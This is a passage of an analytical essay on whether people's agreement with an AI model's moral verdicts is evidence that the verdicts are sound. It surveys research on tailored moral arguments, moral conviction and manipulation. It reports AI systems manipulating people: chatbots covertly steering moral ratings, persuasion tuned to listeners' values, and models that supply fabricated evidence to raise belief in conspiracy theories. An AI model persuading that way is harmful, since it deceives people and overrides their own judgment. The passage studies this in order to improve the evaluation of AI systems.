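In a second paper, *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) showed that reframing can help either political side persuade the other. Conservatives who read an article describing gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans supported same-sex marriage about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than conservatives who read about skiing. An article about equal rights made no detectable difference to conservatives' support. Liberals became more favourable to making English the official language of the United States when an article argued that this would protect immigrants from discrimination.

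The result on official English complicates the endorsement test. The more weight participants gave to fairness, the less they tended to support official English. Yet the fairness argument raised support among those who cared most about fairness by about half a point. So the same value can lead people towards a verdict or away from it, depending on which argument they have heard.

People rarely fit their arguments to the listener's values unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, 74% appealed to liberal values and only 9% to conservative ones. Conservatives writing for liberals also appealed mostly to their own values.

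### Does the argument have to fit?

These experiments compared groups without recording anyone's view beforehand. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) used 2018 data from 375 participants who rated their agreement with nine moral positions from −100 to 100, then did so again a week later. Before the second rating, some read a short argument for each position based on care or fairness, and others read one based on loyalty, authority or purity. For example, one argument against suicide was that it devastates the people left behind, and the other was that life is sacred. The table shows the average change in agreement.

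| | No argument | Loyalty, authority or purity | Care or fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

Liberals responded only to arguments from care and fairness, but conservatives responded about equally to those and to arguments from conservative values. This conflicts with the idea that conservatives need the second kind to be persuaded. It also suggests that someone defending these nine positions could have given everybody the care or fairness argument and been almost as persuasive.

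### How much do models gain by tailoring?

Language models make it easy to write tailored arguments. For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) write five speeches for climate action, one for each moral foundation. The loyalty speech was about protecting the people and places we love, and the fairness speech was about the poor communities that climate change hurts most. The researchers asked 192 people to divide 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found them. Those who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching speech. The researchers found no such match for care or, more surprisingly, for purity, since purity arguments had worked for Feinberg and Willer on the same subject.

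In a later experiment, 320 people each read either the loyalty speech or the fairness speech. They rated a speech as more effective when it suited their politics, but they weren't reliably willing to donate more to the politician who gave it.

Experiments that measured people's views have found little benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used GPT-4 in July 2023 to write political messages for an experiment with 8,587 Americans. Some messages were tailored to the reader's age, occupation, party or other characteristics, some to a different sort of person, and some were generic. Compared with people who read nothing, generic messages raised support for the position by 6.20 percentage points, correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The gap between generic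 and correctly tailored messages could easily be due to chance.

One explanation they offer is that GPT-4 wrote for a stereotype of, say, a young Democrat, which real young Democrats found off-putting. They later agreed, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), that their result doesn't rule out AI benefiting from personalisation.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage from tailoring. They ran two experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024, on immigration and on politics in schools, with 3,681 people in total. GPT-4o's one-sentence summaries of each message's main argument largely overlapped between tailored and generic messages. GPT-4 had changed how it presented the case but mostly kept the same reasons. That kind of tailoring is less of a problem for the endorsement test, because people who accept the verdict are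 still responding to roughly the same argument.

The best-known result in favour of tailoring has weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. They found a calculation error and published an *Author Correction* in September 2026. After the correction, the estimated advantage over GPT-4 without that information is 48.7%, but the margin of error runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the true effect could be large or nonexistent.

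Tailoring only the style of a message may sometimes work better. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, found that messages matched to people's personalities had limited and inconsistent effects until the researchers fixed the core content and varied only the style. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

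Most of these studies tailored messages to demographics or personality rather than moral values, and several used models from 2023 or 2024. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.5 fit its advice to people's values, but they didn't measure whether verdicts changed.

A current model may be able to persuade listeners without much information about them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that people were better than OpenAI's o3 at planning what to reveal to a listener whose preferences were hidden, but o3 was more persuasive in open conversation. A long, generic reply that appeals to care, fairness and loyalty in turn may also suit most readers.

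### Following from one's values, or led by them?

A dissenter who accepts a verdict after reading an argument fitted to their own values may have reasoned well. In one of their 2015 experiments, Feinberg and Willer gave people an article arguing that the military helps disadvantaged people escape poverty and gain equal standing. Liberals who read it supported military spending more than liberals who read an article about national unity and greatness, by about half a point out of five. The researchers' analysis suggests that the first group was more supportive because they had come to see the military as reducing inequality. If it does, people who care about inequality have a reason to support military spending that they may have overlooked.

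People hold many values, and a skilled persuader can probably find one that supports almost any verdict. The liberals in the experiment did not read about what else the government could do for poor people with the money. Their support may show only that something they believed could be used to argue for the article's position, and the same might have been true of the opposite position.

A conclusion can also follow from a bad premise. To persuade conservatives to support universal health care, Feinberg and Willer used an article warning that leaving people uninsured means more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. It raised support for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, by 0.38 points compared with an article about health care as a right. The verdict may be sound, but if readers agreed out of disgust at sick people, their agreement is hardly evidence of that.

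Some of the effect may not come from reasoning. Feinberg and Willer found that disgust partly explained why the contamination text influenced conservatives. They also suggest that conservatives may have taken its author for a fellow conservative, which would make the choice of values a peripheral cue.

### Three listeners and a cash box

Nadia, the treasurer of a village football club, discovers that the coach, a friend, has been taking small sums from the cash box. She reports him to the committee without speaking to him first. Tom, Aisha and Greg all think she acted wrongly. The model judges that she acted rightly, and it gives each of them a different argument. The last column shows what it could have told them if they had started out thinking she acted rightly.

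| Listener | Argument that Nadia was right | Argument that Nadia was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tom, who values loyalty | She owes more to her club than to one friend in it. | A loyal friend would have gone to him first. |
| Aisha, who values fairness | She would have reported anyone else, and personal ties should make no difference. | He deserved a chance to explain before she accused him. |
| Greg, who values authority | The club's rules tell the treasurer to report missing money, and she can't pick which rules to follow. | Discipline is the chairman's job, so she should have left it to him. |

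Suppose all three come to agree that Nadia was right. Before being impressed that people with such different values share a verdict, evaluators should check whether the arguments are consistent. Tom's depends on Nadia owing something special to her own club, while Aisha's depends on personal ties making no difference. The model could remove the conflict by telling both that friendship is no excuse for hiding a theft, but this more modest premise might not have persuaded Tom.

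Greg's argument and Aisha's agree in this case but would conflict in others. Suppose the rules required the treasurer to overlook small sums taken by coaches. Greg's premise would then support keeping quiet, while Aisha's would still support reporting the coach. The evaluators can give the model this version in a new conversation. If the model still concludes that Nadia should report the coach, it doesn't accept the premise it gave Greg, at least not as stated.

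There is some reason to expect this. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, to rate how wrong various acts were from 0 to 4. On average, the models rated breaches of fairness 2.86 and breaches of loyalty 1.50. The loyalty stories may have described milder wrongs, but a model with these ratings could be appealing to loyalty because Tom cares about it, while giving it little weight in its own verdicts. Some models' loyalty ratings also varied a lot when the researchers repeated the questions, so such a model's view of loyalty may be unclear.

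Some people refuse to fit an argument to the listener's values even when they think it would work better. Feinberg and Willer asked liberals and conservatives which of two arguments would work better on the other side, and most picked the one reframed to fit that side's values. Of those who did, 20% of the liberals and 6% of the conservatives said they would not use it.

A model can honestly argue from a premise it doesn't share if it makes clear that it doesn't share it. It could tell Greg that if he thinks officials should follow the rules, he should also think Nadia was right. Greg's acceptance would then show that the verdict fits his values, which is useful for him to know. The evaluators would learn much less from it about whether the verdict is better, unless they also had grounds to trust the premise.

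The evaluators could also let each listener read the arguments the other two received, and then ask for a third verdict. Tom may notice that the model told Aisha that personal ties should make no difference. If he changes his verdict back because he no longer thinks the model meant what it told him, he had been relying partly on its word. If he still thinks Nadia owed more to the club than to her friend, his view doesn't depend on whether the model shares it.

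But some people may change back for poor reasons. In Jansson and Strimling's experiment, some people read arguments based on loyalty, authority or purity. Those who placed more value on fairness and care were less persuaded by these arguments or moved the other way. Greg's argument might therefore put Aisha off a verdict for which she already had a good reason. Evaluators would need to ask what changed her mind, as well as count how many people kept their verdict.

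### When the model could have won them over to the other side

Agreement can be better evidence when people reach it from different premises, because a flaw in the argument given to Tom may not affect those given to Aisha or Greg. That advantage disappears if the model could just as easily have persuaded all three of the opposite verdict with the arguments in the last column. Feinberg and Willer reframed arguments for liberal and conservative positions, but not for both sides of the same question. Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots that pulled people in opposite directions on the same dilemmas, but the chatbots argued from fixed principles rather than from each listener's values.

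Suppose each listener holds five values, and the model can make one argument from each. Each argument has a 40% chance of persuading the listener if the verdict is better and a 20% chance if it is worse, independently of the others. If the model knows nothing about the listener and picks an argument at random, acceptance is twice as likely when the verdict is better, a likelihood ratio of 2. Acceptance would then raise the probability that the verdict is better from 50% to 67%.

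Now suppose the model knows exactly which arguments will work on each listener. It fails only if none of the five would have worked:

P(accept | better) = 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

P(accept | worse) = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The model persuades far more people when it fits the argument to the listener's values, but the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.37, so one person's acceptance raises the probability only to 58%. If Tom, Aisha and Greg all accept, and their responses are independent, the probability rises to 72%, compared with 89% if the model had picked their arguments at random.

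Refusals become more informative, though. Only 8% of listeners would resist this model if its verdict were better, compared with 33% if it were worse, so one refusal lowers the probability that the verdict is better from 50% to about 19%. With a randomly chosen argument, a refusal would lower it only to 43%. Evaluators of a model this good at tailoring would also learn more from each refusal than from each acceptance. Current models are probably much worse at it, given how little they have gained from tailoring in experiments.

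## Do moral convictions resist AI argument more than factual beliefs do?

Some dissenters will reject a model's verdict whichever of their values it appeals to. Ruth had probably never thought about selling a car with a faulty gearbox, so she had much less to defend than someone who has opposed the death penalty for twenty years. If people keep such views even against good arguments, a better verdict could fail the endorsement test just because it concerns something they care about.

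Psychologists have good evidence that moral convictions resist pressure from authorities and majorities, but much less evidence on whether they resist arguments from an AI. In the experiment that comes closest to a fair comparison, a chatbot changed people's views on a morally charged policy about as much as on an economic one.

### What counts as a moral conviction?

Moral convictions are attitudes that people experience as matters of right and wrong. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them from preferences, which are matters of taste, and from conventions, which depend on what a group or an authority has decided. For example, Americans think it is wrong to drive on the left at home but fine in Britain, while people who think torture is wrong usually think it is wrong in both countries.

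The same attitude can be a moral conviction for one person and not for another. Two people may both support legal abortion, one because she would like to have the option and the other because she thinks a ban would be unjust. Researchers therefore ask people how far their feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Moral conviction differs from certainty, since someone can be certain about the quickest way to work without considering it a moral matter.

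People tend to experience their moral convictions as facts. Across 21 issues, those with stronger convictions were more likely to consider their position objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and true for everyone everywhere (0.44). Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2011) explain why this should make people harder for a majority to influence. People often go along with a group because they are unsure of the answer, but someone who sees the answer as a fact doesn't need the group's guidance. People with strong convictions may also feel ashamed or guilty if they give in.

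The experiments that Skitka and colleagues review support this. People with strong moral convictions kept to their views when most others disagreed, even in public, and were less willing to defer to authorities. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld the states' power to decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. How strongly people moralised the issue was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than how legitimate they had considered the court beforehand. In another study, people read about a legal decision, and researchers then gave them a pen and a questionnaire. People were more likely to steal the pen if the decision went against their convictions.

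A court's ruling or a majority's opinion gives people a reason to defer, but it isn't an argument about the issue itself. These studies suggest that people with strong convictions are less likely to accept a verdict just because a model gave it. If one of them does accept it, deference is a less likely explanation than it would be for Ruth. The studies didn't involve AI, though, and people who resist authority may still be persuaded by reasons.

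### How often do reasons change a moral decision?

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) tested whether reasons change people's moral decisions. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, evaluated reasons for their chosen option, the other option, or both, and then chose again. Most people kept their first decision whichever reasons they read. People who saw only opposing reasons switched more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small.

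In Stanley, Henne and colleagues' *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (2019), a follow-up on political questions, 3,001 Americans took a position on one of five issues and then read eight reasons for one side or for each side. Afterward, 85 of the 1,000 who read both sides (8.5%) and 208 of the 2,001 who read only one side (10.4%) changed their position.

The second figure includes people who read only reasons for the view they already held. The closest match to dissenters in an endorsement test is the group that read only opposing reasons, probably about 1,000 people. Even if all 208 switches came from that group, only about 21% of its members would have switched.

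Stanley and colleagues suggest that people resisted because they judged the reasons in a biased way. Some participants read only reasons opposing their position, and others read only reasons supporting it. Among those who kept their position, people who read opposing reasons gave them ratings about 1.8 points lower, on a nine-point scale, than the others gave the supporting reasons. Even participants who said that no reasons had influenced their first choice preferred the reasons that supported it, which suggests that the preference did not come only from having already thought the question through.

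The rates also varied a lot between issues. Across all three groups, 108 of 607 people (18%) changed their position on the gold standard, a system that ties a currency's value to gold, but only 32 of 608 (5%) did so on drone strikes. Few people have strong moral feelings about monetary policy, so this is the pattern one would expect if moral conviction makes people harder to persuade. However, the researchers didn't measure conviction, and people may just have known less about the gold standard.

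About a third of Tamura and colleagues' participants reversed their verdicts on the trolley cases, well above these rates. GPT-4o had written them a connected argument against their own answer, while Stanley and colleagues used short reasons taken from interest groups and websites. Better arguments may therefore persuade people whom a list of points would not. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite several studies in which people sometimes changed a moral belief after reading a compelling counterargument, or after noticing that the belief conflicted with a principle they accepted. They also cite research showing that leaders who abandon a moral stance come across as hypocritical and ineffective, which may give people a motive for holding out.

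### Arguing with conspiracy theorists

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could talk people out of conspiracy theories, whose believers also have a reputation for ignoring arguments. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the model then argued against the theory. Their confidence in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later.

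Someone whose belief falls by 20% usually still believes. A person who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would end at 64 and still think the theory was probably true. If the endorsement test counted only people who accept the opposite conclusion, it would record no change. The same problem arises with moral ratings. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the researchers told the chatbot to lower ratings above the midpoint of a nine-point scale and raise those below it, adding that the change need not be drastic. Someone who moves from 9 to 7 on that scale still holds the same verdict.

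*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from the ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, describes two follow-up studies. Costello and colleagues found in 2025 that the drop in belief came mainly from the facts in the model's replies. Another team found that belief still fell when people thought they were talking to an expert instead of an AI.

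ADL's experiment tested beliefs closer to people's identities and prejudices. It recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk it, and others talked to the same model about working from home. The rest only read a statement that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory and gave no counterarguments. The debunking conversations reduced belief substantially compared with the controls.

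In the experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues, a bare moral recommendation worked about as well as one with an argument. Here the conversation with evidence worked better than the bare statement, perhaps because the evidence was new to people, while most of the arguments about the bridge and the laptop were not. But the statement may also have done worse because people react badly to hearing that their belief is dangerous, and the conversations differed from it in length and attention as well as in evidence.

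### Changing a fact or changing a value

ADL also found that people who started with an unfavourable view of Jews had a more favourable one after the debunking conversation. This could have happened without a change in their values, because someone who resents a group for secretly controlling the media has less reason to resent it once he stops believing that it does.

Many moral verdicts depend on a factual belief. Suppose Omar and Lena both think it would be wrong to let people sell their kidneys. Omar objects because he thinks many poor donors would die from the operation. Lena objects because she thinks body parts should never be for sale, however safe the operation is. If a model gives them good evidence that donors rarely die, Omar may change his verdict without changing his values, while Lena can accept the evidence and still object.

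The endorsement test would count Omar's switch in favour of the model's moral judgment, but the switch mostly shows that he believed what the model told him about surgery. Evaluators can check the model's claim against medical records without asking whether Omar accepts it. They need to do so because Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments suggest that invented figures might have convinced him just as well.

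Evaluators can't check any records to find out whether Lena is right about selling body parts. They would learn more about the model's moral reasoning if she changed her mind, but she is probably harder to persuade. According to Skitka and colleagues, emotions predict changes in moral conviction more reliably than beliefs about harm do. Lena might therefore learn that a kidney market would harm fewer people than she feared and still hold her conviction as strongly as before.

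### A chatbot argues for kidney markets and free trade

Sheen's master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), tested whether chatbots could change people's minds about kidney markets for more than a few minutes. In the first study, 632 Americans rated their attitude to a legal market from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). Some then discussed it with GPT-3.5, which always argued in favour, while a control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. Everyone then rated the idea again, and many did so three more times over the following months.

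Sheen gave the chatbot four kinds of argument. The utilitarian one emphasised the lives a market would save, and the deontological one emphasised people's right to make decisions about their own bodies. The third appealed to emotion. The fourth told a story, and the thesis's example is about Leila, a village woman who needs a transplant. By its last reply, GPT-3.5 was wrongly describing her as a voluntary donor.

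All four kinds of argument raised support at first. The utilitarian argument raised it by 0.65 points and the deontological argument by 0.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table compares everyone who talked to the chatbot with the control group.

| When people answered | People still taking part | Effect compared with the control group (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 632 | 0.42 |
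| One week later | 499 | 0.26 |
| Seven weeks later | 449 | 0.14 (no reliable difference) |
| Eighteen weeks later | 350 | 0.13 (no reliable difference) |

At eighteen weeks, the chatbot group still supported kidney markets more than it had at the start (4.27 against 3.95), while the control group had barely moved. Sheen concludes from this that the change lasted for months. But the difference between the two groups' changes was about a third of a point, with a margin of error of roughly half a point, so the effect could have disappeared by then or been as large as on the first day.

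The finding that only stories still worked after seven weeks has a similar problem. The story group had moved 0.22 standard deviations from its starting point and the utilitarian group 0.19. The first result just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance and the second just misses it, so they give little reason to think that the effects of stories last longer.

In the second study, 573 people discussed either kidney markets or free trade with GPT-4o, and a control group of 294 only wrote down their own view. The chatbot told people either that their own political party supported the policy or that the other party opposed it. Support for both policies rose by 0.27 standard deviations among those who talked to the chatbot, although Sheen had expected views on free trade to be harder to change because people would have thought about it more. A week later, support was still above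 its starting point, by 0.23 for kidney markets and 0.25 for free trade, but people who had talked to the chatbot no longer differed reliably from the control group.

The similar results are some evidence that people aren't generally harder to persuade on moral subjects. They are weak evidence about conviction, because Sheen didn't ask participants how far they saw either policy as a matter of right and wrong. Some people think free trade is unjust to workers who lose their jobs, and others may have no strong feelings about kidneys. Lena and someone with no particular view would be averaged together. Measuring conviction would separate them, but studies of AI persuasion seem to do this rarely, if ever.

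Sheen also asked people a week later what the chatbot had argued. Those who remembered an argument accurately had changed their views no more than those who didn't. People who said they had a vivid memory of the conversation had changed their views slightly more (a correlation of 0.12). If people changed their views because they grasped a reason, one might expect a larger change among those who could still state it. But people can forget an argument and still sensibly keep its conclusion.

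The example conversations suggest why people like Lena might not change their minds. When the user objects that buying and selling kidneys seems immoral and inhumane, the utilitarian chatbot replies with safeguards such as informed consent and financial counselling. That might reassure Omar about exploitation, but it doesn't explain why selling a kidney would be acceptable in itself. A current model might notice that the user objects to the sale itself and respond to that, so evaluators shouldn't assume that people who resisted GPT-3.5 would resist any argument.

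The 20% fall in conspiracy beliefs and the half-point rise in support for kidney markets don't show that factual beliefs are easier to change than moral ones, because the studies used different models, scales and kinds of participants. Costello and colleagues studied only believers, while Sheen's averages include people who already supported a market and had little room to increase their support. Nobody seems to have given the same people a factual argument and a moral one of similar quality and then compared how many changed their minds.

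### When a better verdict fails

Conviction could seriously distort the results of an endorsement test even if it reduces switching only moderately. Suppose that on questions people care little about, 40% of dissenters accept the model's verdict when it is better and 30% accept it when it is worse. On matters of strong conviction, suppose the rates are 4% and 1%. If a verdict passes by winning over at least 20% of dissenters, the model passes on every question people care little about and fails on all the others. Evaluators could then tell from the results how much people care about each question, but not which verdicts are better.

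On these figures, a switch on a matter of conviction would be rare, but it would be stronger evidence than a switch on an easier question. It would raise the probability that the verdict is better from 50% to 80%, compared with 57% for the easier question. A refusal to switch on a matter of conviction would lower the probability only to about 49%. But with 80 dissenters, evaluators would expect about three switches if the verdict were better and one if it were worse, and a couple of careless answers could hide that difference.

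*Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* considers the possibility that reason is so weak in ethics that even sound arguments fail to change people's minds. The history of slavery shows that this failure can last for decades. In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against owning slaves. They appealed to the Golden Rule, which their readers already accepted. The local meeting sent the protest to higher ones, which set it aside. The Quakers' Philadelphia Yearly Meeting did not forbid its members to own slaves until 1776. In 1791 the British House of Commons rejected William Wilberforce's first motion to abolish the slave trade, by 163 votes to 88, and Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807.

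If evaluators had shown slaveholders the Germantown protest against slavery in 1688 and counted how many changed their minds, the protest would almost certainly have failed the test. Moral conviction was probably not the main reason, since many who resisted abolition made money from slavery, and Rawls would have excluded them as judges because of that interest. But excluding them wouldn't have been enough for the protest to pass, because many people who owned no slaves also saw nothing wrong with slavery.

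Good and bad moral arguments can both fail to persuade people, so a model's failure to persuade anyone doesn't show that it is ahead of its time. We recognise the Germantown protest as right because we have reasons to condemn slavery, not because few people accepted it at first. Some resistance to moral arguments is also good. Skitka, in *The Social and Political Implications of Moral Conviction*, finds it reassuring that convictions can protect people from obeying malevolent authorities, but terrifying that they can also motivate violence and contempt for the law. If a model argued that torturing prisoners was fine, evaluators should hope that people's convictions would lead them to reject the argument.

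Evaluators could at least measure how much conviction affects their results by asking dissenters Skitka's questions before showing them the model's reply. They could then compare switching rates among issues that people moralise to a similar degree, so that a verdict on abortion wouldn't be expected to change as many minds as one on the gold standard.

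## Can acceptance be told apart from the result of manipulation?

Strong convictions give people some protection against bad arguments, but Ruth had no strong convictions about selling used cars. If the model had persuaded her by inventing a fatal accident, she would have given the same second verdict as someone who understood the point about the warm afternoon. Evaluators might try to detect manipulation by asking people whether they are glad they changed their minds, waiting to see whether the change lasts, or telling them how the model changed their minds. The first two tests reveal very little. The third reveals more, although a bad influence can pass it and a good one can fail.

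### What makes influence manipulative?

Examples of manipulation are easy to find, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes how a man called Irving could get Tonya to do what he wants by nagging her, threatening to sulk, or making her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his.

Many manipulators need their victims to reason, although some say that manipulation bypasses reason. A politician who believes in nothing can quote scripture to religious voters so that they will conclude he shares their values, which is a sensible conclusion given what he has shown them. Other cases fit the bypassing account better. A reply that played on Ruth's guilt over a sale of her own might push her towards a verdict without giving her any reason to accept it.

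Others say manipulation is hidden influence. This fits a chatbot instructed to steer people without telling them in which direction. It doesn't fit nagging or sulking, which Tonya would almost certainly notice. People also hide harmless influence, as when a teacher doesn't mention that she picked an example because she knew her class would like it.

A third view is that manipulators exploit weaknesses. If Ruth gives in whenever someone disapproves of her, the model could exploit this by calling her first answer disappointing. But it is hard to decide what counts as a weakness. Guilt can cloud someone's judgment, but if Ruth once cheated a buyer, feeling guilty about it might help her see what is wrong with this sale.

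According to Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to get someone to break what the manipulator himself regards as the norms of belief, desire or emotion. If Irving guilt-trips Tonya, for example, he manipulates her on this account if he thinks she has nothing to feel guilty about. Klenk rejects this account and argues that manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator chooses a method for some purpose other than revealing reasons to the other person.

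The trickery account is hard to apply to a language model because it depends on what the manipulator thinks. Klenk's account is easier to apply because evaluators can look at how the model picks its arguments. Suppose the model drafts twenty replies and sends Ruth the one most likely to change her verdict. Every sentence in that reply could be true and relevant, and she might find nothing wrong with it. It would still be manipulation in Klenk's sense, even if it happened to contain the best reason. This is a problem for the endorsement test because the model could select a reply for the opposite verdict in the same way, and Ruth would see only the reply it chose.

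*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) applies the distinction to AI. It contrasts rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, with manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. It also distinguishes between harm caused by the outcome of persuasion and harm caused by the process. A model could therefore wrong Ruth by manipulating her into accepting a correct verdict.

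### Asking people whether they approve

People's approval of an influence can't rule out manipulation if the influence can change the standards by which they later judge it. Asking Ruth whether the model influenced her in an acceptable way would be simple, and letting her decide seems respectful, but the check would be circular because she might be using standards that the influence had changed.

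Suppose the model persuades Ruth that the seller acted wrongly, and also that ordinary people are poor judges of ethics and should listen to AI. When the evaluators ask whether she minds having been influenced, she says no, because she now judges by a standard the model gave her. If the model had instead persuaded her that people should work out moral questions alone, she might have minded.

Approval is then weak evidence even when it is sincere. Suppose 90% of people who switched for a good reason approve of how it happened, and so do 85% of those the model manipulated. If the two explanations are equally likely at first, Ruth's approval raises the probability that she had a good reason only from 50% to about 51%. A complaint would be more informative, raising the probability of manipulation from 50% to 60%.

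Economists and lawyers have had much the same argument about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. For example, an employer might enrol all new staff in a pension plan but let them leave it. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This leaves open when people should judge. Employees who were enrolled automatically may be glad to be saving, while employees at a firm without automatic enrolment may be just as glad to have the money now. If each group approves of its own firm's policy, approval can't show which policy was better.

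Sunstein accepted this in a 2017 paper on the standard. He thinks the standard works well when people had clear preferences before the nudge, or when they admit to a self-control problem, like a smoker who wants to quit. When the nudge itself shapes what people later prefer, the standard may not favour any one policy.

The same limit applies to Ruth. Before the test, she had no settled view on how much a seller owes a buyer, so the reply could have produced her later approval of the model's view. But she presumably already had a view on lying. A few sentences about a gearbox are unlikely to convince her that it is fine to invent a fatal accident, and if she learned that the model had done so, she could condemn it by a standard she held before the test. The reasoning therefore isn't completely circular, but her approval is worth little unless she knows what the model did.

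A change in someone's standards isn't proof of manipulation either. People who read a great novel or study moral philosophy often come away with different standards, and they approve of the experience partly because their standards changed. We wouldn't say they were manipulated, but we can't use their approval as evidence for that.

### Do changes of mind deserve more trust if they last?

Perhaps manipulated judgments fade once the manipulator is gone. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* can be used to test this, because the chatbot's instructions had nothing to do with the merits of the case.

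At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies. For four of the wrongs, one chatbot discussed the case and tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Both ran on Doubao 1.5 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Participants rated each case again straight after the chat, and 47 of them rated the cases a third time about two weeks later.

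| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes the effects as lasting and even growing. The averages moved slightly further over the two weeks, but neither increase was statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that the shifts hadn't faded.

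Both groups moved towards the middle of the scale, and a defender of persistence could argue that both may have improved, since perhaps promoting an incompetent relative really is moderately wrong. But the chatbot chose which way to push each person based on their first rating. It would have pushed an accurate 7 down as readily as an exaggerated one, and nothing suggests that only the exaggerated ratings would have stayed down.

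Regression to the mean is another possible explanation for the shifts, though the researchers say further analyses ruled it out. People who give an unusually low rating on one occasion tend to give a higher one next time, whether or not anyone argues with them, and people who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one. The chatbot always argued in the direction that regression would have moved people anyway. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because they covered both cases that people had rated high and cases they had rated low, so the two drifts would cancel out in the average. Regression could even explain why the shifts seemed to grow, since people remember their first rating for a few minutes but not for two weeks.

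The sample is small for such a striking claim. Only 26 people contributed to the stricter condition. At two weeks, the overall comparison between the persuasive and neutral chatbots barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), after the researchers removed two outliers. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overestimate its size.

Participants may also have known they were being influenced. The researchers inferred that they didn't know from the fact that they found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to change their mind and still like it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested awareness more directly by asking participants what they thought the AI assistant had been trying to achieve, before revealing its hidden incentive.

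Larger political experiments also show that hidden persuasion can last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), GPT-4o argued for whichever position the researchers assigned it, and between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. But most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had disappeared within ten months, for both human and AI persuaders. People forget good arguments too, so if Ruth drifts back to her first verdict by the spring, the evaluators can't conclude that the model manipulated her.

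### Arguing for and against the same conspiracy theories

Ethics has no list of correct answers to check against, so researchers can't easily compare people whom a model has misled with people whom it has informed. They can do so with conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. A model then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random, and the person rated it again. Another AI checked the theories and classified 91% as false.

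The table shows how far belief moved, in points. Except in the third row, the instructions allowed the model to lie.

| Model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
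| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

This is close to a two-sided control on questions with known answers, and the result is discouraging. Without the accuracy instruction, the models moved people towards falsehoods about as easily as towards the truth. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

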